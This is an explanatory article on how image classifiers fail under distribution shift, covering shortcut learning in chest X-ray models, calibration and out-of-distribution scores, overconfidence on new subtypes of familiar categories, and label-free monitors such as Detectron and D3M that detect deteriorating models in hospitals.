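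The group tested other explanations for the gap, but it remained with simpler networks, and with the original networks when a Spanish image counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid-19 in it. The group then swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative image. The network's predicted odds of Covid-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

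These models probably harmed few patients. In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave said that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors normally diagnosed Covid-19 with a laboratory test. The episode mainly wasted research effort. One year into the pandemic, a review found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason.

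### How newer models transfer

The networks of 2018 and 2020 are outdated, but researchers still find large drops in performance between hospitals, along with cases where performance hardly drops. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four public X-ray collections and tested them on the other three. One design's AUC fell from 0.921 on NIH images to 0.516 on images from Stanford Hospital, which is close to guessing.

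Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, also trained on NIH images and tested at Stanford, but the AUC of their version of DenseNet-121, the design Zech's group used, fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. On images from two hospitals in Hanoi, the AUC rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

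Differences between the same two American hospitals cannot alone explain both a collapse in performance and a small dip. Rafferty and Rajan's Stanford labels were generated by software and contained errors, but a network trained on those labels could predict them with an AUC of 0.848, so label errors are not the full explanation either. The teams chose different diseases, images and training methods, and these choices probably matter as much as the hospital does. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) urges similar caution about its own results, because one of its two test sets consisted mostly of patients with scoliosis.

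Other recent systems have transferred well. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports that a Thai system's average AUC fell only from 0.994 to 0.970 on X-rays from 13 hospitals. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, reports drops from 0.95 to 0.91 for a prostate cancer detector and from 0.91 to 0.90 for a chest scan classifier.

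However, a good AUC does not guarantee good decisions. A system flags a disease when a patient's score passes a threshold, and the AUC does not depend on that threshold. If every score falls by the same amount, the ranking of patients is unchanged, but fewer of them are flagged. This seems to have happened to Chapagai's network with edema, or fluid in the lungs. It flagged 42% of the cases at NIH but only one case in 121 at Stanford, although its ranking there was still good, with an AUC of 0.83. Rafferty and Rajan mostly saw the opposite error, in which networks at new hospitals flagged nearly everyone, so no standard correction would have fixed both errors.

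### What the remedies achieved

Training on more hospitals is the most obvious remedy, but it also creates the shortcut when the hospitals have different disease rates. Zech's two-hospital network scored higher in Indiana than either single-hospital network, though with 39 cases the difference may be chance. Equalizing the disease rates nearly closed the gap between the pooled and Indiana scores, but it also made the pooled score much lower. Developers can only equalize what they have recorded, and Zech's group learned about the inverted colors only afterward. Geirhos and colleagues add that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts.

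Removing the marker takes less work, but it would have helped little at NIH, where most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital. Developers can also search an image collection for shortcuts before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes tests that found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early Covid-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. Such tests can rule out only the kinds of shortcut they were built to find.

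A more ambitious approach changes the training itself. In adversarial training, a second network tries to identify the hospital from the first network's internal features, and the first network learns to minimize

(error in predicting the disease) − λ × (error in predicting the hospital),

where λ sets how much the second term counts. The features should then keep information about the disease and lose information about the hospital. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes an experiment of this kind on tissue slides. The AUC for recognizing the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The review warns that the hospital may also carry real medical information, for example because sicker patients go there, and that the method can erase this too.

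Related methods look for features that predict the disease equally well at every hospital (invariant risk minimization) or train for the best result on the worst-performing group (Group DRO). *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared adversarial training, rebalancing the data, and splitting a network's features into a disease part and a shortcut part. These methods helped when the false correlation in the training data was strong, and rebalancing combined with splitting worked best. But all of them used labels for the misleading feature, such as the patient's sex. Methods that remove information about an image's source also fail when the source coincides perfectly with the disease, as in the Covid-19 collections, because removing the source removes the diagnosis too.

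Some shortcuts are also the same at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 when a drain was present and 0.770 when it was not. Such a network is most likely to miss patients who have not been treated yet. A method that searches for features stable across hospitals would still keep the drain as a feature.

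The remaining option is to test at each new hospital, which would have exposed the edema failure at once. Chapagai and colleagues recommend using a local sample to reset the thresholds. This requires a lot of labeling when a disease is rare, since a hospital with a 1% pneumonia rate must label 10,000 images to find about 100 cases. A network could also pass the test partly by recognizing a patient's sex, which DeGrave's group found networks could do at new hospitals too, if Covid-19 were more common in one sex at both the training hospital and the new one. The group concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

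A model's performance can vary even within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a Covid-19 model on two sets of patients from the same institution, collected over overlapping periods. The AUC was 0.76 on the set that had also supplied the training images and 0.67 on the other.

All these remedies depend on foresight. Developers must know which feature to balance or remove, have training hospitals where the feature's link to the disease differs, or test somewhere that link no longer holds. None of these conditions is met for a scanner setting introduced after development, so developers at some hospitals have turned to alarms that run continuously.

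### Why the model's confidence gives little warning

The token-reading classifier in the example above is perfectly calibrated on its training data. Exactly 30% of the patients it gives a 30% chance of pneumonia have it. If a third hospital uses the same token as A but has a pneumonia rate of 1%, the classifier will still assign 30% to everyone there, because it uses only the token. Its confidence is based on the same evidence as its answer, so misleading evidence makes both wrong.

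Real networks use a mixture of shortcuts and medical signs, and their confidence gives some indication of whether they are right. Chapagai and colleagues tested how well a score's distance above the threshold separated correct flags from false ones. The AUC was between 0.61 and 0.69, which is better than chance but weak. In Hanoi, 57% of DenseNet-121's flags were false, as were 42% of the more confident half.

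Heatmaps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, and many developers hope they will let a doctor see when a network has relied on the wrong thing. Chapagai's group measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest. Adding this number to a monitor based on confidence never improved the monitor's AUC by more than about 0.01. At NIH, flags with heatmaps centered on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong than others with similar confidence. In Hanoi, they were more likely to be right, so a monitor tuned at NIH performed worse there.

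This is partly because, in a network like DenseNet-121, the values in the full heatmap add up to the score, apart from constants. The heatmap shows where the evidence for the score lies but adds no new evidence, and in a false alarm that evidence usually lies in the chest too. DeGrave's group did use heatmaps to uncover shortcuts, but they looked for patterns across many images and then confirmed them by experiment, which a doctor with one patient's X-ray cannot do.

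A monitor could instead check whether the images come from an unfamiliar hospital. This should be easy, because networks recognize hospitals well, but it would not show whether the model was failing. The monitor would probably have raised an alarm both in Hanoi, where Chapagai's network ranked patients better than at home, and at Stanford, where it missed 120 of 121 cases of edema.

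## Image classifiers that stay confident on unfamiliar kinds of familiar things

When the chest X-ray networks failed at a new hospital, their confidence gave only a weak warning. Confidence is still the most common basis for a monitor, because every classifier computes it along with its answer. Researchers have spent a decade trying to correct or replace it. Their methods work fairly well on damaged pictures and pictures of unrelated things. They do much worse on clear pictures of a new kind of familiar thing, such as a ship when the network learned the category "vehicle" from airplanes and cars.

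### How a network computes its confidence

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number, or logit, for each category. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If z₁ to z_K are the logits for K categories, the probability of category k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)],

and the network's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. For example, logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "horse" give probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. The exponential function grows so fast that raising the cat logit from 4 to 6 would raise the confidence to 98%.

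This formula doesn't guarantee that answers with 84% confidence are right 84% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. But they found that confidence can rank answers well even when its value is misleading. On CIFAR-10, their network's wrong answers had an average confidence of 80%, yet confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.93. A monitor can therefore flag the answers with the lowest confidence. Researchers call this confidence score the maximum softmax probability, and newer methods are usually expected to beat it.

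### Calibration error and temperature scaling

To measure how far confidence is from accuracy, researchers sort a network's answers into bins by confidence. In each bin b, they compare the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers n_b in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Suppose a network gives 1,000 answers. On 600 of them, its average confidence is 95% and 90% are right. On the other 400, its average confidence is 70% and 60% are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

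Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that accuracy had improved over the years while calibration had become worse. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories, a small network design from the 1990s had a calibration error of 4.9 points, compared with 16.5 for a 110-layer ResNet. They explain that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its measured error further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

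Guo and colleagues also found a correction that takes little compute. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before applying softmax. Engineers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit held-back examples. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 84% to 63%. "Cat" is still the top answer, so accuracy does not change. On the 110-layer ResNet, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.5 points to 1.3. The method assumes that the held-back examples and the future inputs come from the same source, and a distribution shift breaks that assumption.

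### Energy and distance

Softmax discards some information. It depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 4, 2 and 1 give the same confidence as logits of 14, 12 and 11. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps their overall size:

E = −log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

For the two sets of logits above, the energies are −4.2 and −14.2. Training tends to lower the energy of familiar images, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar image. In one example, a CIFAR-10 network was 100% confident about a familiar image and 99% confident about a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of its categories. The energies were −11.2 and −7.1, which are much easier to tell apart. With 5% of familiar images wrongly flagged, using confidence detected an average of 49% of unfamiliar images across six collections,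 and using energy detected 67%.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the layer before the logits, where the network represents each image as a list of numbers called features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, averaged the features of the training images in each category to find its center, μ. They then measured how far a new image's features f are from the nearest center:

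d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

The matrix Σ describes how features normally vary within a category, so a deviation counts for more in a feature that usually varies little. If one feature has a typical spread of 4 and another a spread of 0.5, and the two vary independently, a deviation of 2 adds 0.25 to d² in the first and 16 in the second. The distance can flag an image far from all the training data even if the network's confidence is high. When a CIFAR-10 network was shown house numbers, using confidence detected 32% of them and using the distance detected 55%, both at a 5% false alarm rate. Two refinements, including one that combined distances from several layers, raised the distance's detection rate to 96%.

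These tests are easy in that house numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so good results may not carry over to a subtle shift.

### Deep ensembles and the 2019 comparison

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained networks of the same design on the same data from different random starting points, and recommended using five. The networks mostly agree on familiar images. Where more than one rule fits the training data, they may have learned different rules and so give different answers, which lowers the average confidence. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 95% and another gives it 15%, their average is 55%.

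Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of such methods under shift. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as blur, each at five strengths. They also tested text, genetic sequences and a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, whose inputs they shifted by replacing some of the values at random. Accuracy fell as the shifts grew stronger, and confidence did not fall enough to match. These are some of their calibration errors, in percentage points:

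| Shifted data | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, 75th percentile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 5.3 |
| Ad clicks, median | 9.7 | 11.3 | 10.0 |

Ensembles did best on images by a wide margin, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Doubling the width of a single network did not help, so the gain did not come just from having more parameters. Temperature scaling worked well under mild shifts but much less well under strong ones. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a short article about the same study, Snoek and Nado (2020) warn that temperature scaling often made calibration worse on shifted data. The table shows this only for the ad clicks, where ensembles did not improve calibration either. On the genetic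 sequences, many of which came from bacteria absent from training, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more.

The study shaped later work, but its image tests used visibly damaged photographs. A person would expect a classifier to struggle with a heavily blurred photograph.

### New subtypes of known categories

In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) tested a shift that does not change image quality. They trained networks to recognize broad categories using some subtypes of each, then tested them on other subtypes of the same categories. The right answer was always a category the network had learned.

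Their largest task, built from ImageNet, had 25 categories, such as dog, fruit and building. The training images covered 383 subtypes, and the test for new subtypes covered 3,872 others. Two smaller tasks used 17 categories of living things and 26 of man-made objects, with two familiar and two new subtypes in each category. A fourth used 25 biological orders from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and held back half of the 6,854 species. These are the results for ResNet-50, a standard design, on familiar and then new subtypes:

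| Task | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| Living things | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| Man-made objects | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| iNaturalist | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 10.3 → 19.3 |

On the ImageNet task, the network made 39 errors per 100 images of new subtypes, but its confidence implied only about 18.

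The pattern held for all five designs tested, from AlexNet (2012) to a vision transformer and ConvNeXt. Accuracy on new subtypes fell by 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist and by 29 to 40 points on every other task, including a low-resolution one based on CIFAR-100. Confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points. Calibration error was 2 to 22 points on familiar subtypes and 9 to 46 points on new ones. The vision transformer had the largest calibration error on new subtypes in all three ImageNet-based tasks, so a more modern design did not prevent the problem.

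The drop in accuracy varied enormously between categories. The ImageNet training data contained 117 subtypes of dog, and accuracy on new ones fell only from 98.7% to 96.0%, with a calibration error of 2.2 points. It contained three subtypes of big cat, and accuracy on new ones fell from 96.0% to 5.3%, with an average confidence of roughly 86%. Many of these errors may have been fairly mild, since "cat" was a separate category in the task, but a monitor based on confidence would have missed most of them.

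In general, the fewer subtypes a category had in training, the more overconfident the network was on new ones (the rank correlation was −0.82). To check that variety was the cause, Su and colleagues trained networks on one to four subtypes per category while keeping the number of images the same. Going from one subtype to four raised accuracy on new subtypes from 26% to 46% and reduced the extra calibration error from 31 points to 23. Counting subtypes is therefore a practical check for developers to make before deployment, though it is only a rough guide to any one category. Vegetables had 11 subtypes in training and still fell to 50% accuracy, while footwear, with four, stayed at 60%.

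### Visible damage lowers confidence more

A drop of 11 points in confidence is hard to interpret without a comparison, so Su and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, again at five strengths, to the test images of familiar subtypes. For each kind, they estimated the strength at which it would reduce ResNet-50's accuracy by as much as the new subtypes had. They then compared the drops in confidence at that strength, averaging over every kind of corruption that could be matched.

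When corruption and new subtypes reduced accuracy equally, corruption lowered confidence by an average of 17.3 points and new subtypes by 9.9. The difference appeared on all four tasks. The drops were 18.6 and 10.8 points on the ImageNet task, and 19.0 and 8.9 on living things. The iNaturalist comparison (8.3 and 3.8) is the weakest, since only three kinds of corruption were mild enough to match the accuracy loss from new subtypes.

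The study's most important result is that confidence responds more to visible damage than to unfamiliar content, two things that earlier experiments had mixed together. A plausible reason is that blur weakens all the features a network relies on, while a sharp picture of a strange animal still has fur, legs and grass, any of which can strongly favor some category. A monitor that passes a test on blurred images, as many published ones have, may therefore miss much of the accuracy loss from a new subtype. Corruption also left the network overconfident, though, lowering accuracy on the ImageNet task by about 30 points and confidence by less than 19.

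### What recalibration and the three scores recovered

Su and colleagues then tried the standard repairs on ResNet-50. They chose a temperature using held-back images of familiar subtypes, since nobody would have labeled images of the new ones in advance. They also tested how well each score separated new subtypes from familiar ones, measured by the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Task | Calibration error on new subtypes, before and after temperature scaling | AUC of confidence | AUC of energy | AUC of Mahalanobis distance |
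|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 21.7 → 17.8 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Living things | 27.6 → 19.6 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Man-made objects | 26.5 → 18.7 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| iNaturalist | 19.3 → 8.3 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

Temperature scaling removed between 18% and 57% of the error. A more flexible method, which gives each category its own multiplier, did slightly better on the ImageNet task but worse on the other three, probably because it fitted the familiar subtypes too closely.

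A single temperature could in principle remove most of the remaining calibration error. When the group chose T using labels from the new subtypes, it was about 2 to 3 instead of 1.2 to 1.7, and the error fell to between 2 and 5 points. But the same temperature made the network's confidence far too low on familiar subtypes, where the error rose to about 10 points. Engineers would need a way to recognize new subtypes so they could apply the higher temperature only to those.

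None of the three scores detects new subtypes well. At a threshold that flags 5% of images from familiar subtypes, confidence flags 12% to 16% of images from new ones, except on iNaturalist, where it flags only 6%. The Mahalanobis distance, which worked well on house numbers, does slightly worse than guessing. Su and colleagues trained these networks only to name the broad category, so training did not require them to preserve the differences between subtypes. A new subtype's features therefore fall among those of the familiar ones.

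This test may be stricter than a monitor needs, because most new-subtype images on the ImageNet task were still classified correctly and require no alarm. It matters more that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which it still did to some extent. On new subtypes, the AUC for this separation was 0.78 on the ImageNet task, down from 0.93 on familiar ones, and 0.85 on iNaturalist, down from 0.90. These AUCs are well above what the chest X-ray networks' confidence achieved.

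### Why rescaling does not repair the order

Many systems answer when confidence is above a threshold and pass every other case to a person. Suppose a network calls a leopard a dog with 95% confidence and correctly calls a blurred spaniel a dog with 80% confidence. Any threshold that sends the leopard to a person also sends the spaniel. If engineers rescale the two confidences to 70% and 60%, they are better calibrated, but the leopard still has the higher confidence, so raising the threshold still sends the spaniel to a person first.

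Lower confidence still helps if the threshold stays at 80%, because both cases now go to a person, who corrects the leopard's label. But this catches the error only by giving the person more cases to check, and the person still checks them in the wrong order. Where people can check only a fixed number of cases, as in a hospital that uses confidence to decide which scans get a second reader, rescaling changes almost nothing.

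With two categories, temperature scaling leaves the order of cases by confidence unchanged. With more than two, it can swap some cases, because the scaled confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other categories. These swaps do not seem to help in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but did not bring abstention any closer to the ideal, in which a system answers all the cases it would get right before any it would get wrong. Ensembles did bring abstention closer to that ideal, because averaging several networks changes the order of the cases. The most obvious gap in Su and colleagues' study is that they did not test ensembles on new subtypes.

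AURC measures how well abstention works by averaging the error rate over all possible shares of cases answered, so lower is better. On the ImageNet task, it rose about 18-fold, from 0.011 on familiar subtypes to 0.196 on new ones. But as *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) warns, AURC rises whenever accuracy falls, even if the network ranks its answers by confidence as well as before. With an error rate of r, a perfect ranking gives an AURC of r + (1 − r) × ln(1 − r), and a random ranking gives r. For the new subtypes, these limits are 0.09 and 0.39, so the network's ranking was about 35% of the way from perfect to random, compared with about 8% for familiar subtypes. The ranking did get much worse, but by less than the 18-fold increase suggests.

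### Pretraining and newer networks

Su and colleagues trained all their main networks from scratch, each on a single task, but engineers today more often start from a network pretrained on a large general collection. The group also tried this on the ImageNet task, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's standard 1,000 categories. Accuracy on new subtypes fell nearly as much as before (28 points instead of 30), but confidence fell more (14.5 points instead of 11.2), and the extra calibration error shrank from 19.2 points to 12.8.

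With pretraining, confidence also became nearly as responsive to errors on new subtypes as on corrupted images, falling by 0.52 and 0.56 points respectively for each point of accuracy lost. The AUC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.45 to 0.75, presumably because a network that has learned 1,000 fine categories keeps more of the differences between subtypes. These results cover one network on one task, but they suggest that the severe form of the failure comes largely from training only on broad labels.

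*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) is even more encouraging. It compared three newer designs that benefit from extensive pretraining (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones. On ordinary ImageNet images, the newer networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with a calibration error of 9.4 points, while an older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an error of 3.8.

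Under distribution shift, the ranking reversed, and the newer networks were better calibrated than the older ones. On ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test set, calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones. On the much harder photographs of ImageNet-A, the newer networks' calibration stayed about the same, while the older networks' got much worse. Hekler and colleagues found the same pattern on 95 sets of artificially corrupted images.

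This is partly because two errors cancel out. Shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in every network, which brings an underconfident network's confidence closer to its accuracy. But the rise was also smaller in the newer networks than in the older ones, which is a real improvement, and ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shift. Underconfidence is the safer error for a monitor because it sends people too many cases rather than too few.

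It also makes temperature scaling, the standard repair, risky. Tuning a network on ordinary images before release could make its confidence less reliable on shifted images afterward. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary images from 9.4 points to 1.6, but it did so by removing the underconfidence that would have helped under shift. On the most heavily corrupted images, it raised EVA's calibration error by 3.4 points.

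The two studies are compatible. ConvNeXt appears in both, and the small version that Su's group trained from scratch had a calibration error of 25 points on new subtypes in the ImageNet task. So the design alone does not produce good calibration, and pretraining and the rest of the training recipe probably matter more. But Hekler and colleagues did not test new subtypes, so we don't yet know how much of the problem remains in the best current networks. Some of their findings also did not carry over to medicine. On four collections of medical images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether old or new.

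Other approaches besides pretraining are also promising. Plex, described by Tran and Lakshminarayanan in 2022, combined large pretrained networks with a cheaper form of ensemble and a last layer designed to represent uncertainty. It set records on many of 40 test datasets and could decline to classify a picture that showed neither a cat nor a dog. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) presents a training method that had lower calibration error than most rival methods at every strength of corruption on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also reports good calibration for a language model under shift. Both results concern corruption or unrelated content, so they show that networks can assess themselves better, but not that they do so on new subtypes.

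Ensembles may also help less than they did in 2019. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites evidence that they are not always better calibrated than their members. That would make sense for newer networks that are already underconfident, because averaging usually lowers confidence further. According to *ShiftGuard* (2026), large comparisons keep finding that plain confidence is hard to beat with more elaborate scores on well-trained classifiers.

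Pretrained networks can still be overconfident on unfamiliar images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained networks for satellite and other geographic images, without retraining them for each task, and found that their confidence was unreliable in the cases where a system would need it to decide whether to abstain. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that represents uncertainty directly, gave the least overconfidence under shift at similar accuracy, though calibration on ordinary data got worse. The networks' internal features changed along with the calibration failure, but the measures that showed this describe whole sets of images, so they are better suited to flagging batches of data than single images.

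## A hospital alarm that works without the right answers

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off software that warned staff when a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems, had begun to raise many false alerts after Covid-19 patients arrived. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is concept shift, because the correct prediction for the same fever had changed. The software did not use a deep network, but one trained on the same patients could have failed in the same way.

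Nurses noticed the problem. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's:

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first Covid-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
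| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In each of the eight weeks before the first Covid-19 case, 9% or 10% of patients had an alert. A program that tracked only this share across the 24 hospitals would have shown a clear change within two weeks of the first case. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient.

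But Wong and colleagues counted alerts without measuring their accuracy, so the rise does not show whether the alerts were wrong. Hospitals had canceled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have covered 14% of the 6,634 patients who remained. The rest of the rise came from additional alerts, some of which may have been correct.

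Tracking changes also does not reveal that a model was poor from the start. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a Michigan study of nearly 30,000 patients from 2018 and 2019, in which a sepsis algorithm missed two-thirds of cases. A monitor that used those years as its baseline would have treated that failure as normal.

Slower shifts are harder for staff to notice because the extra errors don't arrive all in one month, but the loss can still be serious. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports on a sepsis predictor trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. Per 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, it made one more missed diagnosis and seven more false alarms than it would have made at its original performance.

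### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The most direct automatic check is a two-sample test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between two batches of data. For a single measurement such as temperature, engineers can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It measures the largest gap

Z = max |F_old(v) − F_new(v)|,

where F(v) is the share of patients with a value of v or less. Suppose 90% of last year's patients had a temperature of 38°C or below, compared with 70% of this week's, and the gap is no larger at any other temperature. Then Z is 0.2. Chance would almost never produce such a gap between two batches of 1,000 patients, but it often would between two batches of ten.

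An image contains thousands of numbers, so software must first reduce it to a few. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of doing this on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. The best method was to run both batches through the classifier itself and compare the probabilities it assigned to each category. With ten categories this takes ten tests, so each test needs a stricter threshold (0.5% instead of 5%) to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

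This method detected 19% of the simulated shifts from ten images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. Small shifts, such as faint noise or slight rotations, were much harder to detect. The method detected none of them from ten images, 14% from 100 and 54% from 10,000.

Such tests also flag harmless changes. When Rabanser and colleagues applied them to the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which should come from the same source, the tests reported a shift. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set. In another experiment, the old photographs showed 100 objects from one side and the new ones from the other. The tests detected the change, but the classifier remained about as accurate. A hospital's patients change with every season, so a monitor like this could raise alarms all year.

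The same tests can miss a small but harmful change. Ginsberg (2023) reports in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* that one network's accuracy fell from 87% on the CIFAR-10 test set to 77% on CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt version. Given 50 of the new images, the test on the classifier's probabilities raised an alarm in only 12% of trials. A network trained to tell old images from new ones raised one in 4%, no better than its 5% false alarm rate.

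### Training a second model to disagree

Ginsberg's method, Detectron, checks whether the training data determines the answers for new inputs. If all the rules that fit the training data give the same answers on a new batch, those answers are probably as reliable as before. If some give different answers, they cannot all be right, and the training data doesn't show which one is.

To look for such a rule, Detectron further trains a copy of the deployed classifier to keep its answers on the training data while contradicting the original on as many of the new inputs as possible. It then sets aside the inputs on which the two disagree and trains another copy on the rest, up to five times.

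A network that trains for long enough can learn to disagree about anything, even familiar images, so Detectron stops training early. Before testing new images, it runs the same procedure on 100 batches of familiar ones and sets the alarm threshold so that only 5% of those batches exceed it. With 50 images per batch, 83% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches exceeded the threshold.

The drawback is having to store the training data alongside the running system and train new networks for every batch. Training five copies took less than two minutes on one graphics processor, which is tolerable for small images. Hospitals may face a bigger obstacle, since privacy rules may forbid keeping old patient records on every machine that runs the model.

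### How D3M works

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) also use disagreement in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, but their algorithm, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), needs neither the stored data nor the retraining.

The network's modified last layer outputs a bell curve for each logit, with a mean and a spread, instead of a single number. The network's answer is the category with the highest average probability over these curves. Users receive this answer unchanged by the monitor.

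Before release, engineers calibrate the monitor on familiar inputs that they held back from training. They need no labels for this. For each input in a batch of size m, the software draws a set of logits from the bell curves, converts them into probabilities with softmax, and picks a label at random according to those probabilities. One pass through the batch gives one alternative set of answers, and its disagreement rate is

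d = (number of inputs where the alternative label differs from the network's answer) / m.

The software draws 5,000 alternative sets and keeps the highest rate, φ. It repeats this for 1,000 familiar batches, which gives 1,000 values of φ.

In use, the software collects a batch of m new inputs and calculates φ the same way. For a false alarm rate of 10%, it raises an alarm if the new φ is among the top 10% of the stored values.

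A toy version with five images and four alternative sets shows the calculation:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's answer | cat | dog | ship | frog | truck | |
| Alternative A | cat | dog | ship | frog | truck | 0% |
| Alternative B | cat | cat | ship | frog | truck | 20% |
| Alternative C | dog | cat | ship | frog | car | 60% |
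| Alternative D | cat | dog | plane | frog | truck | 20% |

The highest rate is 60%, so φ = 60%. Suppose ten familiar batches gave values of 0% twice, 20% seven times, and 40% once. A threshold between 20% and 40% would flag one familiar batch in ten. The new batch is well above that threshold, so D3M raises an alarm, although nobody has checked whether any of the answers are wrong.

The formula also shows that D3M depends closely on ordinary confidence. Nguyen and colleagues effectively used no temperature scaling for CIFAR-10 and the hospital records, so the chance that a random label differs from the network's answer is exactly 100% minus the network's confidence. A batch with an average confidence of 90% has an average disagreement rate of 10%. D3M keeps the highest rate instead of the average, but the highest rate also rises when confidence falls.

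A batch monitor can work even though confidence falls too little on unfamiliar kinds of familiar things, because the fall only has to be detectable. The 11-point fall that Su and colleagues found on ImageNet is uninformative for one image but easy to detect in an average over several hundred. The method fails when errors increase but confidence does not fall at all.

### What the tests found

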